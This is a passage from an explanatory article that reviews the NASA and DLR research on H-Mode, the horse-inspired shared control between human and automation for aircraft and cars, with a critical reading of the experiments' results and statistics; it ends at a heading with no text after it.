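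NASA's Tight Rein was close to manual flight. The automation planned no path of its own and put no steering force on the stick unless it detected an imminent conflict. DLR was investigating a version in which the pilot would feel the automation's preferred path even in Tight Rein. The pilot would know earlier what the automation would do, but would have to tell a suggestion from a warning by the strength of the push, whereas in NASA's version any push is a warning.

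### How hard the automation may resist

*Haptic-Multimodal Flight Control System Update* (Goodrich, Schutte and Williams, 2011) describes the later NASA system in more detail. Pilot and automation both apply force to the same stick, and the stick's resulting position is the command. If the automation pushes right with a force of 10 newtons and the pilot pushes left with 15, the stick moves about as far left as a 5-newton push would take it, and the aircraft turns gently left. Unlike the formula with λ, this method doesn't set shares of authority in advance. Influence depends on how hard each side pushes, and the pilot can feel the automation's force while the automation senses the pilot's.

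The designers set the balance of control between pilot and automation by deciding how strongly the automation pushes. In the 2006 design, the automation first alerts the pilot to a hazard through the displays and the stick. If the danger passes a threshold, it applies enough force to turn the aircraft away unless the pilot resists. A pilot who has to continue can push back, and once it is clear that the pilot understands the danger and intends to continue, the automation may reduce or stop its resistance. *The Naturalistic Flight Deck System* (Schutte, Goodrich and colleagues, 2007) describes this as a "measured degree of resistance" that makes sure the pilot has noticed the system's warning.

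The automation gives way because it may be wrong. Its map may be out of date, or it may have no information about why the pilot needs to fly close to something. Goodrich and colleagues remark that no system in 2006 could reliably tell an empty bag from a chunk of concrete. But it is hard to tell from a force sensor whether a pilot is "informed", because a pilot who can see that the map is wrong may push just as hard as one who hasn't noticed a mountain. The displays help by showing what the automation has detected, though the automation still can't confirm that the pilot has looked at them.

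### Entering a holding pattern

A holding pattern is a loop that an aircraft flies around a fixed point while it waits, for instance for permission to land. In the 2006 design, a pilot in Tight Rein starts by steering towards that point. The main display shows the point as a transparent pole in the landscape, along with a marker for where the aircraft is heading. The pole covers the altitudes available for the pattern, so the pilot chooses both the place and the altitude by holding the marker on part of the pole. The system rounds the altitude to the nearest suitable step.

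Once the marker is steady, the automation recognises what the pilot may be trying to do and highlights the holding pattern, but control does not shift yet. When the pilot gives the "yes" signal, a magenta line appears along the path the automation will follow, and the feel of the stick changes to indicate that the aircraft is now in Loose Rein. If several procedures fit the same spot, the pilot has to choose between them with another signal.

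The pilot does not type anything, and the aircraft is already flying towards the right place when the automation takes over. An error like the one at Cali would be harder to make, since the pilot would have to aim the aircraft at the wrong place. The offer also deals with Norman's worry about machines that guess what their users want, because the automation shows its guess and waits for the pilot's response.

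### If the pilot does nothing at decision height

On an instrument approach, decision height is the height at which the pilot must either have the runway in sight or climb away (a missed approach) and try again. Goodrich and colleagues designed their aircraft to require pilot input at this point.

The aircraft flies the approach in Loose Rein. At decision height, the pilot must confirm that landing is safe. If the pilot confirms, the aircraft switches from approach to landing, and the pilot can still shift its aim point with light pressure on the stick. Otherwise, it starts a missed approach. In general, when the pilot does not respond to a request, the aircraft gives increasingly strong cues, then switches to whatever is safer.

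The automation never treats a pilot's inaction as agreement to land. This adapts the memorandum's rule for failures to a machine that can't stop in mid-air. It also reveals when a pilot has collapsed. Goodrich and colleagues point out that with conventional automation, an incapacitated crew can go unnoticed for a long time, as happened on the Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart.

A missed approach only delays the landing, however, even if the pilot is unconscious. The team imagined that the aircraft would then declare an emergency and divert to a suitable airport, but in 2011 they still described automatic landing as a feature of an advanced version. Another difficulty is that pilots get used to confirming, and one who has pressed "yes" at decision height many times may eventually do so without looking at the runway.

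### Why the aircraft would not fly a whole route

The NASA team chose not to give H-Mode an airliner's ability to fly a whole stored route. They based this partly on the metaphor, since horses don't worry about what will happen hours ahead. Their practical aim was to keep the pilot aware of the flight by giving them something physical to do at regular intervals. A system that deals only with the next few actions also needs a smaller set of signals, which makes misunderstandings less likely when time is short.

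Long-term planning went into a separate system. In the Naturalistic Flight Deck, NASA's wider concept for aircraft with a single pilot, Schutte, Goodrich and colleagues divided the cockpit into an "Actual" system, which flew the aircraft and used H-Mode, and a "Notional" system for planning. They modelled the planner on a crew member or flight dispatcher, with no horse involved. It could work out a route, check it against the weather and show it on the displays, but the pilot had to start each major turn or change of altitude. (The same memorandum credits Flemisch with developing H-Mode and much of the concept of operations.)

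Schutte, Goodrich and Williams (2012), in *Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*, also argue that if a pilot programs a wrong turn an hour in advance, the mistake shows up only when the aircraft turns, and by then the pilot may not remember making it. If the pilot has to start the turn, the effect follows within seconds. They claim that the pilot will never have to ask what the aircraft is doing, because the pilot has just commanded it. That is too strong, since a pilot can give a command by mistake or lose track during a long straight leg, but the question should come up less often.

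The design relies on the pilot remembering to make the next move, which creates a new way to fail because people are bad at remembering to do things later. Schutte and colleagues call this a potential "Achilles Heel". The automation therefore reminds the pilot before each decision point, and again if the pilot misses it, so the flight partly depends on the reminders working.

### The motion simulator

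Turbulence shakes both the aircraft and the pilot's arm, making it harder to steer toward a spot on a display, so the team tested H-Mode in a moving cockpit simulator at NASA Langley. Goodrich, Williams and Schutte (2008) concluded in *Piloted Evaluation of the H-Mode, a Variable Autonomy Control System* that H-Mode could usefully complement or replace conventional interfaces, and that it remained useful in turbulence.

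Five people flew the simulator with cockpit motion but no turbulence, with turbulence but no motion, and with both. Turbulence without motion corresponds to flying a drone from the ground, where the pilot doesn't feel the aircraft shake. Participants aimed at a path and joined it, joined a path by flying close to it, held a track, took horizontal and vertical junctions, and avoided conflicts. They rated each task from 1 (best) to 10 on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to judge how much work it takes to fly an aircraft to a given level of performance.

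Goodrich and colleagues reported in 2011 that ratings typically got slightly worse in turbulence, but that participants did not find the change objectionable. All five said the system was easy or very easy to learn. They also thought turbulence added less difficulty than it generally would with conventional automation, but they were relying on memory and expectation because they had not flown a conventional system in the study. The evaluation made it less likely that turbulence would rule out H-Mode, but with five participants and no comparison system, it could not show that H-Mode was better than what pilots already had.

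### The Haptic Flight Control System

By 2011 the NASA team called its design the haptic-multimodal flight control system, or Haptic Flight Control System (HFCS). It kept the horse metaphor and the Tight Rein and Loose Rein modes. Its main technique was "Point to Program". The pilot aims the aircraft at a published path, the display highlights the path, and the pilot pulls a trigger on the stick. The automation then works out how to join the path and follows it. If the pilot pulls the trigger without aiming at a path, the aircraft holds its present direction. A moderate push on the stick adjusts that direction, and a stronger one returns the aircraft to Tight Rein.

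The speed lever worked in much the same way. For example, the pilot could select a point on the route, move the lever while watching the predicted arrival time change, and pull the lever's trigger when the prediction matched the desired time. Schutte and colleagues describe this as combining three "languages" in one interface. Pilots already used one for stick and throttle movements, another for headings, speeds and altitudes, and a third for places and clock times.

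Triggers and buttons now did much of what a relaxed hand or a double tick had done in the 2005 trials. A trigger is less like a rein, but a pilot who falls asleep won't pull it. The HFCS could also join a path without a trigger pull if the pilot flew close to the path and lined up with it. This saves effort, but it changes the mode without an explicit request from the pilot, and such changes had surprised the airline pilots Sarter and Woods surveyed.

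Goodrich and colleagues at NASA now also wanted to make personal air vehicles, small aircraft that people could use like cars, but they thought full automation was too far off and too hard to certify. They considered about 40 hours of training a credible long-term goal, compared with around 150 flight hours for a private pilot qualified to fly on instruments. Their target for fatal accidents was one per million flight hours, at a time when the rate for small aircraft was 13 per million.

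Much of the hope for such short training came from the inner-loop control and pathway displays, which don't depend on the horse metaphor. In a 1994 NASA simulator study by Stewart, the non-pilots took off, flew a circuit and landed without previous training when they had simplified controls and a path drawn on the display. *Automotive-Inspired Inceptors and Control Laws Designed for Simplified Piloted Flight* (Ali, 2016) reports that they completed only two of seven runs with the simplified controls off. NASA's trials of the HFCS used people who could already fly, partly because they needed less training and could compare the HFCS with existing technology. The trials did not test whether a beginner could learn to use it in 40 hours.

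### The 24-pilot experiment

The largest NASA test compared the HFCS with manual flight and full automation. Twenty-four pilots each took part for 12 hours over two days. They flew a simplified model of a Dash 8, a twin-engined regional aircraft, on a desktop simulator with an active side-stick. The simulated airspace covered a fictional island with seven airports. For each flight, the pilot planned a route on paper, entered it into an electronic planner and flew it. During the flight, the experimenters asked for changes such as a different runway or a detour parallel to the route.

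In the manual condition, the pilot steered throughout, against random winds. Under full automation, the aircraft followed the entered route and the pilot made any changes in the planner. In the HFCS condition, the automation flew each straight segment and returned control to the pilot at its end. The pilot then steered towards the next segment and pulled the trigger to give control back to the automation. All three conditions had the same path display, and the pilot got a sound and a vibration before each turn. Each pilot flew four times, once in every condition and a second time in one of them.

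The experiment tested a reduced version of the idea. The simulator controlled speed automatically in every condition, so the experiment did not test the speed lever. Between segments, the HFCS behaved essentially like the manual condition. In the terms used earlier for cars, the pilot and automation mostly traded control at each turn rather than sharing it continuously. The experiment therefore provides more evidence about leaving out preprogrammed routes than about negotiating through a stick.

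As side tasks, pilots also watched for dots on a screen and added pairs of two-digit numbers at their own pace. From time to time, the experimenters blanked the displays and asked questions such as what the next waypoint was or what colour the last dot had been. This technique, called SAGAT, measures situation awareness by testing what people know. The pilots also rated their own awareness and workload. The main results from Schutte and colleagues are below. A dash means they gave no figure for that condition and measure.

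| Measure | Full automation | HFCS | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the flight, out of 224 | 138 | 149 | – |
| Correct answers about the side tasks, out of 224 | – | 113 | 101 |
| Own rating of awareness of progress along the route | 15.3 | 16.9 | – |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | – | 12.5 | 16.6 |
| Effort (lower is better) | – | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Sums answered per minute | – | 4.3 | 3.4 |
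| Mean time to notice the automation failure | 117.0 s | 26.4 s | – |
| Pilots preferring it for flying alone | 6 | 15 | 3 |
| Pilots preferring it with the side tasks | 7 | 16 | 1 |

The clearest result was that mental workload and effort were lower with the HFCS than in manual flight. Those differences were large and statistically significant, but the differences in physical demand, time pressure, frustration and self-rated performance were not. The pilots answered more sums per minute with the HFCS, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

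Automation that flew the straight segments could be expected to reduce the work. Full automation is the harder comparison, and when asked to choose, the pilots rated it as having the lowest workload. None of them picked the HFCS as the most or the least demanding. Goodrich and colleagues called this a "Goldilocks" spot, neither too much work nor too little. But a condition that mixes manual and automatic flight will almost inevitably have a workload between the two, and whether an intermediate workload is best depends on what pilots notice and how well they respond.

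### Noticing the failure

One of each pilot's four flights included a failure in which the automation switched off without an alert. All the pilots eventually noticed, taking an average of 26.4 seconds with the HFCS (standard deviation 7.4) and 117.0 seconds under full automation (standard deviation 116.8). The reported statistics imply only eight flights in each group, so the wide spread under full automation means that at least one pilot took more than three and a half minutes.

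Schutte and colleagues report the difference as significant at the 5% level. Their test assumes that times vary by about the same amount in both groups, which they clearly did not. A version of the test that allows for unequal variation gives a p-value of about 0.06. The difference in average times is large enough to take seriously, but testing it properly would require a larger experiment.

The two groups also had different cues that the automation had failed. Under full automation, the aircraft stayed in a turn and flew in circles. With the HFCS, the pilot finished a turn, tried to hand over, and found that the automation would not take the aircraft back. This difference favours the HFCS, but it is also a real consequence of the design, since a pilot who uses the automation every few minutes will soon find out if it has stopped working. The result might differ for a failure halfway along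 a straight segment, when the HFCS pilot has no reason to touch the controls.

The experiment also did not test the weakness that Schutte and colleagues had identified. The pilots got a reminder before every turn, and the researchers planned to study what happens when the reminders fail in later work.

### Situation awareness and preference

The HFCS did not clearly improve pilots' situation awareness over full automation, although this is where it should help most if full automation leaves the pilot out of the loop. Pilots answered 67% of the SAGAT questions about the flight correctly with the HFCS and 62% under full automation, a difference that was not significant. They rated their awareness of position, heading and progress slightly higher with the HFCS, but only the difference for progress was significant. That difference was barely significant, which is weak evidence because three ratings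 were tested.

Schutte and colleagues suggest that the sample was too small or the questions too few to detect a real difference, and they may be right. They also stress that every result was in the direction they had predicted, but several of the measures came from the same flights and would be expected to be correlated. The pilots felt somewhat more aware with the HFCS, but the study did not detect an increase in what they knew.

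The preference result holds up better, although the published analysis was flawed. The researchers compared the 15 pilots who chose the HFCS for flying alone with the six who chose full automation as if the answers came from two separate groups of 24, when each pilot had made one choice among three. Testing the 15–6–3 split against an even one still gives a clear result (p < 0.01). The preference for the HFCS over full automation is less certain, because a split of 15 to six or wider would occur about 8% of the time if pilots had no preference between the two. The pilots had also spent two days with a new and interesting system in its developers' laboratory, which may have influenced some of them.

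Schutte and colleagues also describe their pilots inconsistently. In the abstract, they call the pilots instrument-rated, meaning qualified to fly by instruments in cloud or poor visibility, but in the method section they say that none were, and that each had between 50 and 300 hours of flying. A year earlier, Goodrich and colleagues had described the pilots in the same experiment as instrument-rated, with a fairly high number of hours. The difference affects how to read the results, because a pilot without instrument training may find it harder to follow a path on a display by hand, which would make manual flight look worse.

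Schutte and colleagues also make a smaller error in the SAGAT comparison with full automation. They report a chi-square value of 1.73, but their own counts give about 1.17. Their p-value of 0.29 roughly fits the lower figure, so 1.73 may be a copying error, and the difference is not significant with either value. More generally, they analysed the flights as though a different person had flown each one, when the same 24 pilots flew in all the conditions. It would have been better to compare each pilot's results across conditions, which might have revealed more differences.

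### What became of the NASA work

No version of H-Mode or the HFCS seems to have flown in a real aircraft. In 2006, Goodrich and colleagues thought it would be fairly straightforward to build a flying version on an existing research aircraft, such as a Beechcraft Bonanza with experimental fly-by-wire controls. Five years later they still listed flight tests as future work, especially for take-off and landing. Ali's review dates the NASA work from 2003 to 2012 and mentions only simulator evaluations. There is no published notice that NASA formally ended the work, but the 2012 experiment is the last one in Ali's review, which includes none of the follow-up studies that Schutte and colleagues planned.

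A real aircraft would have needed more reliable flight controls as well as a good stick. The fly-by-wire systems in civil aircraft at the time could fail in ways that left the pilot flying without electronic assistance. Airline pilots train for that, but a personal air vehicle's owner with 40 hours of instruction could hardly cope. Goodrich and colleagues therefore needed simplified controls that would keep working through all but extremely improbable failures, which they called a major technical challenge in 2011. They thought the stick and displays could go into existing aircraft sooner, without the new flight controls, but the pilots would then need more training.

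## 2005 to 2009: the first car experiments at DLR and in Munich

H-Mode had to work faster in a car than in NASA's simulated aircraft. A pilot joining a holding pattern can take several seconds to aim and confirm, but a driver on a country road has perhaps a metre to spare on each side and constantly corrects the steering.

Flemisch and colleagues presented the H-Metaphor at a European transport congress in Hannover in June 2005. Flemisch's team worked on the car version at DLR's Institute of Transportation Systems in Braunschweig, where they built an assistance system that combined lane keeping, a response to leaving the lane, and help with speed. This first DLR project, H-Mode I, did not have Tight Rein and Loose Rein. *Haptisches Feedback im Spektrum von Fahrerassistenz und Automation* (Schieben, Damböck and colleagues, 2008) describes how its successor added them.

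The successor, H-Mode II, was a joint project of DLR and the Institute of Ergonomics at the Technical University of Munich, funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG). It was running by April 2008 and still running in February 2010. In October 2007, Flemisch and colleagues had described H-Mode as work at DLR and NASA Langley only. The DFG lists two completed H-Mode grants under Flemisch's name, "H-Mode, an intuitive control interface to an intelligent vehicle" and "H-Mode2KFF: From H-Mode to cooperative vehicle guidance" (both titles translated). The "2" in the second title means "to", so H-Mode2KFF is not H-Mode II. The DFG also names Klaus Bengler of the Munich institute as an applicant for H-Mode2KFF.

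The partners split the work. DLR developed steering and speed together, while Munich concentrated on speed. Both used active side-sticks and the theatre technique.

### Why a stick?

The Munich engineers thought a car's controls were largely left over from older machinery. Damböck and Kienle make this argument in an issue of the institute's magazine edited by Bubb (2008). The steering wheel has its shape because drivers once had to supply the force to turn the front wheels, and the accelerator exists because a cable used to run from it to the engine's throttle. A car only moves along the road and across it, yet the driver needs a wheel, two or three pedals and sometimes a gear lever. If electronics carry the commands instead, the driver can use a single stick, moving it sideways to steer and forwards or backwards to change speed.

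Another argument for the stick is haptic. An accelerator pedal can push back to suggest going slower, but it can't indicate how hard to brake, because the brake is a separate pedal. A stick can press the hand towards "slower" and "left" in one movement.

Damböck and Kienle acknowledge that with electronic controls, the driver no longer feels the road through the steering. Motors therefore have to restore some of that feeling, and Schieben and colleagues describe two ways of doing it. In a force-feedback stick, the stick's position is the command, and the motor varies the force on the driver's hand to convey what the car is doing. In a position-feedback stick, the driver's force is the command, and the stick moves as the car responds. The second kind resembles handling an ordinary object, which moves when pushed.

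Researchers in Munich had long worked on such controls. According to Schieben and colleagues, Bolte showed in 1991 that a control with active position feedback made lane following significantly more stable than a conventional steering wheel did. People react faster to touch than to sight, and the delay in the control loop was half as long.

Damböck and Kienle proposed that the stick should convey only what to do, and that a display or sound should explain why. This partly solves the problem that drivers can't tell the reason for a tug from touch alone. But it means they again have to look at a display, at least when the reason matters.

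### The DLR prototype

DLR's stick guided the car continuously along its lane in both modes, so in Tight Rein it gave more guidance than NASA's stick did. The guiding force in Tight Rein was weak, and the stick also pushed back slightly when the driver exceeded the speed limit. In Loose Rein the same forces were much stronger, and the driver only had to add a little force in curves and to accelerate.

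Loose Rein also used double ticks, for example to settle which way to go at a fork. The designers left these out of Tight Rein for the time being to avoid overloading the hand of a driver who was already steering.

If the car left its lane, the driver entered what the team called a "virtual gravel pit", after the gravel beds that slow cars running off a racetrack. It escalated in three steps:

1. The driver felt a tick, a small extra threshold of force, which was only meant to inform.
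2. The stick vibrated as a warning.
3. The stick pushed back towards the middle of the lane and towards a lower speed.

The vibration was equally strong in Tight Rein and Loose Rein because leaving the lane is just as dangerous in both. Schieben and colleagues add that users in earlier trials had said they expected this kind of intervention from an H-Mode vehicle. Norman criticised the Honda system for doing the opposite and switching itself off.

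The driver can also use the force threshold to signal to the automation. *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who pushes through it to show that leaving the lane is intentional. The driver needs no indicator or button for this but, as with NASA's stick, the automation can't reliably distinguish a deliberate hard push from an accidental one.

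### Speed control in Munich

The Munich team asked staff and students what they would expect of a car that behaved like a good-natured, trained horse, then built a speed control from the answers. In Tight Rein, respondents wanted full control at all times, so the stick felt normal below the automation's limit for acceptable speed. At that limit the driver felt a step in force, and beyond it the stick pushed back harder the faster the driver wanted to go. If the speed became dangerous, the stick also vibrated, but the driver could still go faster by pushing harder.

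In Loose Rein, the automation held a set speed, which the driver could adjust within limits. Schieben and colleagues describe two ways to set it. The driver can bring the car to the desired speed by hand, and the automation then holds it. Alternatively, in the "tick dialogue", the driver gives the stick short ticks to raise or lower the speed in steps, as with cruise control buttons, and the automation can respond or make suggestions with its own ticks.

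The first method feels more similar in Tight Rein and Loose Rein, which Schieben and colleagues consider an advantage. But it leaves more to interpretation, because a driver who speeds up briefly to pass a lorry may not want to stay at that speed, whereas a tick is an explicit request. In April 2008 the team was still programming both versions and planned to test them with 12 people.

### The ten-driver study

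Flemisch and colleagues report that DLR tested its own prototype in a moving driving simulator with ten drivers. The five women and five men were aged 18 to 59 and had varied jobs and driving experience. They drove in the right-hand lane of a winding two-way road 3.5 kilometres long, with a speed limit of 50 km/h and no other traffic.

Everyone drove with four degrees of automation: manual, Tight Rein, Loose Rein and fully automated. In the manual condition, drivers steered with the stick and had no help. In the fully automated condition, the car drove itself and drivers could take their hands off the stick. They did each drive once with a side task and once without. In the side task, a place name appeared on a monitor to the driver's lower right. The driver had to find it on a map among 19 others and read out the number next to it. The experimenters told drivers to work on the task only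 when the driving allowed.

The study took two days, and the drivers spent most of the first practising with the stick. On the second day, they used the theatre set-up to show what they expected of Tight Rein and Loose Rein, then tried the prototype without instructions. They learned how it worked before going into the simulator.

Drivers solved an average of 6.6 search tasks in manual driving and 35.2 under full automation, and the number rose at each level in between. Slower driving could explain only a small part of this more than fivefold increase. The fully automated car had a conservative speed controller, which gave drivers a little more time on the road, but the average speeds in all four conditions were between 32 and 41 km/h, so the extra time could account for at most about a quarter more tasks.

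Workload fell as automation increased. Schieben and colleagues had published figures for the first eight drivers, who rated their effort and mental demand on the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. These are the means while doing the search task, with standard deviations in brackets:

| | Manual | Tight Rein | Loose Rein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 13.7 (3.7) | 12.2 (3.2) | 9.7 (4.4) |
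| Mental demand | 14.4 (3.3) | 14.3 (3.3) | 9.3 (2.5) |

Loose Rein made a clear difference to mental demand, while Tight Rein made almost none. Tight Rein's advantage in effort is small enough that it could easily be chance with eight people. Schieben and colleagues conclude that both modes reduce effort, which the table supports well for Loose Rein but only weakly for Tight Rein.

The car also kept to its lane more precisely with more automation. The standard deviation of its lateral position, which is larger the more a car weaves, was lowest under full automation and a little higher in Loose Rein, where the driver still had some influence. This is roughly what one would expect from stronger forces towards the middle of the lane, so it is better evidence that the controller worked than that the drivers improved.

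The drivers understood the two modes as intended. The first eight rated who was in control on a ten-point scale, where higher numbers meant more control by the car, and gave Tight Rein 4.1 and Loose Rein 6.6. They found both modes easy to learn, rating them 5.5 and 5.75 out of 7. Loose Rein scored slightly higher for usefulness, safety and pleasantness.

Frustration was low overall but peaked in Loose Rein. Flemisch and colleagues attribute the peak to a single participant who had specific problems with how much authority the automation had, but they give no further details. Fixing this may only take minor tuning of the forces, but one in ten is a lot if it reflects how many people would struggle against the stick. Full automation avoids the problem because the driver isn't trying to steer.

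Drivers liked full automation a great deal, which Flemisch and colleagues call remarkable, and they found it the least frustrating. These results alone would have been a good argument for leaving the driver out.

### When the automation failed

At the end of each driver's last run, the automation failed in a curve. A warning sound alerted the driver, who had to take over at once. Five drivers were in Loose Rein at the time and five were in the fully automated condition.

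All five drivers using full automation left the road, while all five using Loose Rein took over in time to stay on it. Some of the Loose Rein drivers briefly crossed into the opposite lane, which was empty. With oncoming traffic, some of them might have crashed head-on.

Flemisch and colleagues gave no significance test, but Fisher's exact test can be applied to their results. It gives the probability of a split this extreme if the condition made no difference. Five of the ten drivers left the road, all in the fully automated group. There are 252 ways to choose five people out of ten, and only one picks exactly those five. A two-sided test also counts the opposite extreme, in which only the five Loose Rein drivers leave the road, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

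So the result is unlikely to be luck, even with ten people, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for five out of five reaches down to a true rate of 48%, and the interval for none out of five reaches up to 52%. The test also assumes that the two groups didn't differ in any other way, and Flemisch and colleagues don't say whether they assigned drivers to the groups at random.

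The harder question is why Loose Rein drivers did better, because the two conditions differed in at least three ways.

Most obviously, the Loose Rein drivers were holding the stick, while the others were free to let go, and a driver has very little time to reach for it in a curve. If a car is doing 36 km/h in a bend with a radius of 100 metres and carries straight on when the automation fails, it is about a metre and a half off its path after 1.7 seconds. A driver who takes a second to find the stick has used most of that time.

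Loose Rein drivers had also been steering, so they had a recent feel for how the car responded. They had to add some force in curves, so when the automation failed they were probably already pushing in the right direction and only had to push harder. The fully automated drivers had to go from not steering to doing all of it, using a control they had first practised with a day earlier.

Attention also matters, because a driver who has to help in every curve needs to look at the road now and then, whereas a passenger can look at a map throughout the curve. Flemisch and colleagues don't report where the drivers were looking, or whether they were doing the search task at the time.

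The experiment still works as a comparison of two complete designs, since holding the stick and helping to steer are both part of Loose Rein. But it doesn't show which part produced the result, and that matters a lot for deciding what to build. If hand position explains the result, a fully automated car that requires a hand on the stick would do just as well without shared control. If attention explains it, a camera that checks where the driver is looking might be enough. To separate the explanations, the team would have needed at least one more group, such as drivers who kept a hand on the stick but did not use it to steer.

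The test was also about as hard on full automation as it could be, because the car stopped steering at the same moment it gave the warning. Engineers could build a hands-off car that keeps steering for several seconds after the warning, or that brings itself to a stop. The experiment is good evidence against a hands-off car that can fail without notice, but it provides little evidence about one with a backup.

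The NASA experiment with 24 pilots also included a failure, but it was silent, and the experiment tested how long pilots took to notice it. In the DLR study the alarm alerted drivers to the failure, so the study tested only how they physically took over. Its result was much more one-sided than NASA's.

Flemisch and colleagues called the data preliminary, said it still needed proper statistical analysis and advised readers to use it with caution. They suggested only that highly automated driving might strike a better balance than full automation between reducing workload and keeping drivers able to take over. They also pointed out that the drivers had given their favourable ratings of full automation before the failure, and that opinions after a failure would need further research.

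In the same study, Schieben and colleagues asked the drivers what else they would expect to be able to do at the wheel. In Tight Rein, the drivers thought they could turn to other things only briefly, as in an ordinary car. In Loose Rein, they suggested activities ranging from phone calls and operating the navigation system to working on a laptop. This is a concern because a driver who is typing has neither hand on the stick, and Loose Rein then lacks most of what may have saved the five drivers in the curve.

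### Stick or wheel?

Drivers used the stick in all these comparisons, even when driving manually. They had years of experience with a steering wheel but had only just learned to use the stick, which probably made manual driving look worse than it is and help from the automation look more valuable. With a wheel, they might well have completed more than 6.6 search tasks while driving manually.

In *Towards an H-Mode for highly automated vehicles*, Kienle, Damböck and colleagues (2009) compared a conventional steering wheel and pedals with several configurations of an active side-stick. They concluded that two-dimensional controls could combine communication between driver and automation with "acceptable drivability".

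Calling a stick "acceptable" doesn't rank it above the wheel for driving itself. The argument for the stick was that it can carry more haptic information, so it only had to be good enough to drive with. Its being acceptable doesn't establish whether the extra information is worth giving up a control that everybody already knows.

*Evaluation Of Active Sidesticks As Alternative Controls In Real Traffic*, a comparison on real roads from RWTH Aachen University, reached similar results. It found no difference in acceptance between a steer-by-wire car with side-sticks and a car with a conventional wheel. Participants liked the small hand movements and rated the sticks well for driving pleasure, but they drove marginally better with the conventional system. This is a decent result for an unfamiliar control, but it is unlikely to persuade a carmaker to remove the steering wheel.

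### Approaching a slower car

DLR went on to test H-Mode in a fixed simulator with an active steering wheel and with active accelerator and brake pedals that it had developed itself. Heesen, Kelsch and colleagues (2010), in *Haptisch-multimodale Interaktion für hochautomatisierte, kooperative Fahrzeugführung bei Fahrstreifenwechsel-, Brems- und Ausweichmanövern*, used this simulator to work out what should happen when the car comes up behind a slower vehicle on a motorway. The driver can change lanes or brake, and the longer the driver and the automation put off the decision, the fewer options are left.

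The team called this growing urgency "tension" and divided it into levels according to the time left before a collision. The first boundary was roughly the point at which drivers usually decide to change lanes. The second left enough time for a distracted driver to react, and the third enough for an attentive one. The last was the latest moment at which the automation could still prevent the crash by itself.

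| Tension | Tight Rein | Loose Rein |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No signal | Double tick on the wheel, suggesting a lane change |
| Medium | Accelerator pushes back with growing force | The same, but starting a second earlier |
| High | Double tick on the accelerator, then growing vibration | The same, plus partial automatic braking |
| Maximum | Automatic full braking, or swerving if it is too late to brake and there is room | The same |

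Loose Rein starts earlier because its driver may be doing something else and needs time to return to the driving task. From the high level onwards, both modes give the same signals because the situation is equally urgent. The driver could step in at any point up to the emergency manoeuvre, but the prototype restricted what the driver could do during it. This is a real departure from the 2003 memorandum, in which the rider could always take back command. Heesen and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction depends on very reliable sensors.

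Before driving, the six participants heard about the H-Metaphor and rated what they would expect of such a car, then did the same for an "electronic co-pilot" and a "co-system". They expected the horse-like car, more than the other two, to feel what its driver was doing and to let the driver feel its intentions. Their answers also varied less for the horse than for the alternatives on almost every item. Heesen and colleagues suggest that the horse may give people a more concrete idea of the automation. With six people, this is only weak evidence against the objection that the metaphor means little to drivers who have never ridden.

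Five of the same six people expected Loose Rein to change lanes by itself while there was still plenty of time, but the prototype only suggested the change and left the decision to the driver. A driver who expected the car to change lanes could keep waiting until it started to brake.

Participants first drove without instructions, as if they had picked up a hire car and not read the manual. Ratings were positive throughout, and slightly better for Loose Rein. But most participants did not consciously notice the growing force on the accelerator. Heesen and colleagues think it may have built up so gently that people adapted to it. Everyone recognised the double tick and vibration that followed, and took them as urgent.

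This is awkward for a concept that depends on small continuous forces. Drivers can't learn what the automation intends from a push they don't notice, though it might still make them ease off unconsciously. The experiment didn't measure that effect. A push strong enough to notice may become annoying on a long drive. The team wanted to improve the signal and considered adding visual cues, and perhaps sounds. Several participants expected sounds, which the team had left out because it thought cars already made too many.

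After the participants had learned how the system worked, they rated it more useful and easier to follow. Only their rating of control in critical situations went down a little. Heesen and colleagues suggest this may be because many participants believed on the first drive that they had carried out the emergency manoeuvres themselves, but knew after the training that the automation had briefly taken control.

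## 2008 to 2011: the European HAVEit project

While DLR was testing H-Mode in its simulators, some of the same researchers were working with carmakers on HAVEit (Highly Automated Vehicles for Intelligent Transport), a much larger project that ran from early 2008 to July 2011. Continental, a German car parts supplier, led 17 partners from industry and research. The EU paid €17 million of the €28 million budget, as Schieben (2012) reports in *The HAVEit project*. HAVEit was separate from H-Mode, but it shows which of H-Mode's ideas manufacturers kept when they built vehicles they hoped to sell.

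The project description on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, starts from the claim that driver mistakes cause 95% of accidents. That figure is a weak argument for automation because it leaves out the accidents that drivers prevent and those that automation might add. The description's other argument, that existing assistance systems tended to switch themselves off when a situation became critical, is closer to the H-Metaphor. Norman had criticised the Honda system for the same behaviour. HAVEit's partners wanted the car to hand control back to the driver step by step.

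### Seven vehicles and three modes

The partners showed their vehicles in Sweden in June 2011. DLR (2011) reports four cars, two trucks and a bus. One system steered a car through motorway roadworks, and one of the trucks could follow a traffic queue by itself. Volkswagen's car drove along motorways at up to 130 km/h while the driver watched, according to Autozine's *Volkswagen presents Temporary Auto Pilot* (2011). The hybrid bus advised its driver on how to save fuel, which had little to do with sharing control. CORDIS's *Assisting drivers, saving lives* reports savings of up to 8%.

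Those vehicles demonstrated applications. The other three demonstrated safety technology, such as electronic brakes for a truck, according to eeNews Europe's *HAVEit project proves series maturity of automatic driving*. One of these three was DLR's FASCar II, a steer-by-wire car. It carried the Joint System, a prototype that several research institutes had built to work out the principles for the rest of the project.

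All the vehicles used the same three modes, which the driver selected, in DLR's car by pressing a button:

- In **assisted** mode, the driver did the driving, and the steering wheel moved slightly as a warning if the car was about to leave its lane.
- In **semi-automated** mode, the car also controlled its speed and its distance from the vehicle in front.
- In **highly automated** mode, the car steered as well, and drivers could take their hands off the wheel. They still had to watch the road and were still responsible for the car.

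On today's SAE scale, that is Level 2.

HAVEit took the names of its modes from the scale that DLR had published in 2008. Heesen and colleagues put the two H-Mode settings on the same scale, with Tight Rein in the assisted region and Loose Rein in the highly automated one. As automation increased, H-Mode raised the forces on steering and speed together, while HAVEit gave the automation one whole task at a time, first speed and then steering. HAVEit's semi-automated mode therefore involved very little sharing of control.

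### How the Joint System planned

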